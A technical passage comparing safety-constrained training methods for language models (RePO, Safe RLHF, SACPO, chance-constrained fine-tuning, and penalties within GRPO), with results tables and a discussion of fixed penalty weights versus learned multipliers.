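Starting from Alpaca-7B, RePO produced answers that GPT-4 judged safe 72.0% of the time, compared with 51.2% for Safe RLHF and 59.5% for SACPO. It also gained helpfulness by the reward model's scores, while the other two lost some. RePO used Safe RLHF's published cost model, so a better cost model can't explain its higher safety rate.

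*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) limits how many safety examples get worse during supervised fine-tuning. For each example, it measures the rise Δ in the model's loss on a known safe answer. Its chance constraint allows Δ to exceed 0.1 on at most 5% of examples. Counting violations gives no usable gradient, so the method replaces the count with an upper bound, the average of max(0, 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1)), which simplifies to the average of max(0, 10Δ). It therefore limits the average rise in loss, with decreases counted as zero, much as RePO penalizes rectified harm. This limit is far stricter than allowing 5% of examples to exceed the threshold.

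Their method has no stored multiplier. If L is the task loss and g is the bound minus 0.05, each step adds the gradient of g with weight

max(0, (κg − ∇g·∇L) / ‖∇g‖²)

where κ sets how quickly g may approach zero. The weight is zero when the ordinary step already respects the limit. Otherwise it gives the smallest correction that does.

The method was tested by fine-tuning on tasks where harmful examples made up half the data. After Qwen3.5-4B was fine-tuned this way on a sentiment task, 34.0% of its answers to harmful prompts were harmful, compared with 54.6% after plain fine-tuning and 35.0% before any fine-tuning. The method kept the model about as safe as it was at the start but didn't make an unsafe model safe.

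They also solved the same constrained problem with a primal-dual method, which uses a multiplier:

| Task | Harm: direct correction / primal-dual | Accuracy: direct correction / primal-dual |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 32.4% / 34.6% | 93.0% / 93.5% |
| Mathematics | 30.3% / 38.0% | 14.0% / 15.5% |
| Sentiment | 31.7% / 31.1% | 94.0% / 94.0% |

The direct correction does much better only on the mathematics task. In the main experiments, harm on that task had a standard deviation of 5.2 points across seeds, so even this gap could be due to chance. Unlike the primal-dual version, the direct correction also doubles the time per training step.

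### The same penalties inside GRPO

None of these three methods used GRPO, so their behavior there is inferred from the formulas. A rectified penalty on the batch average is the same for every answer, so subtracting the group's mean removes it, just as it removes the λd term. To have any effect, the penalty must weight each answer's own cost by ρ while the batch is over budget and by zero otherwise. Pandit and colleagues do this in PPO by switching the cost part of the loss on and off.

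The four-answer group from the section on Constrained GRPO shows the result if a developer computes r − ρc and then normalizes:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Advantage, penalty off | Advantage, ρ = 2 | Advantage, ρ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1.34 | −1.70 | −1.73 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.3 | 0 | −1.34 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

Raising ρ from 2 to 20 barely changes how strongly training discourages the harmful answer, but it nearly removes the preference for helpful answers among the harmless ones. As the penalty switches on and off, training alternates between treating all harmless answers as about equally good and rewarding the harmful answer most. On Han's harmful prompts, where reward and cost come from the same score, normalizing after applying ρ would cancel it entirely. Normalizing before applying ρ would preserve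 the weight, but ρ = 20 would then produce very large updates unless the developer also divided by 1 + ρ.

RePO's rectified cost differs between answers, so subtracting the mean does not cancel it. Rectifying a yes/no cost, however, changes nothing, because 0 and 1 stay the same. The average of such a cost is also the rate of harmful answers, so a chance constraint would differ from a constraint on the average only if it limited the share of *prompts* with a high harm rate.

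A developer could approximate a per-prompt limit by applying the penalty only in groups whose own harm rate exceeds the budget. This approximation is crude when groups are small. With a budget of 0.10, a single harmful answer triggers the penalty in a group of eight but not in a group of sixteen.

Entesari and Fazlyab's correction would be less sensitive to normalization. Near the limit, halving the gradient of g doubles the gradient's weight, so the correction stays the same. But GRPO would need separate gradients for reward and cost, and the constraint would have to cover the model's own answers, which Entesari and Fazlyab leave to future work.

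### Finding a weight and moving it to another scorer

The argument for multipliers is that searching for a fixed weight can take several training runs. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give the example of a developer who wants a neural network with half its parameters removed. Searching for the right linear penalty took seven training runs, while a constrained method took one. They add that lowering a weight can look like routine tuning, whereas anyone checking the model can see that a stated budget has been loosened.

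Their criticism applies to linear penalties, and they explicitly exempt penalties on violations. A rectified penalty has an explicit budget, and in principle any sufficiently large weight works. In their non-convex example, the multiplier worked only with a PI controller that had enough damping, so the learned approach also requires tuning.

A penalty weight that is large enough for one scorer may be too small for another. If a new scorer's costs are half as large and the budget is halved to match, the minimum ρ doubles. A dual update could find the new value during the run. With the open readout, Han's fixed weight of 2 did worse than calibrated budgets with a multiplier. CARGO-VL's fixed penalties also did worse than its adaptive ones on most measures. However, both tests used linear penalties.

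Neither approach corrects for a scorer whose average is wrong. A rectified penalty compares the same measured average with the budget, so the bias Han describes can leave it permanently on or off.
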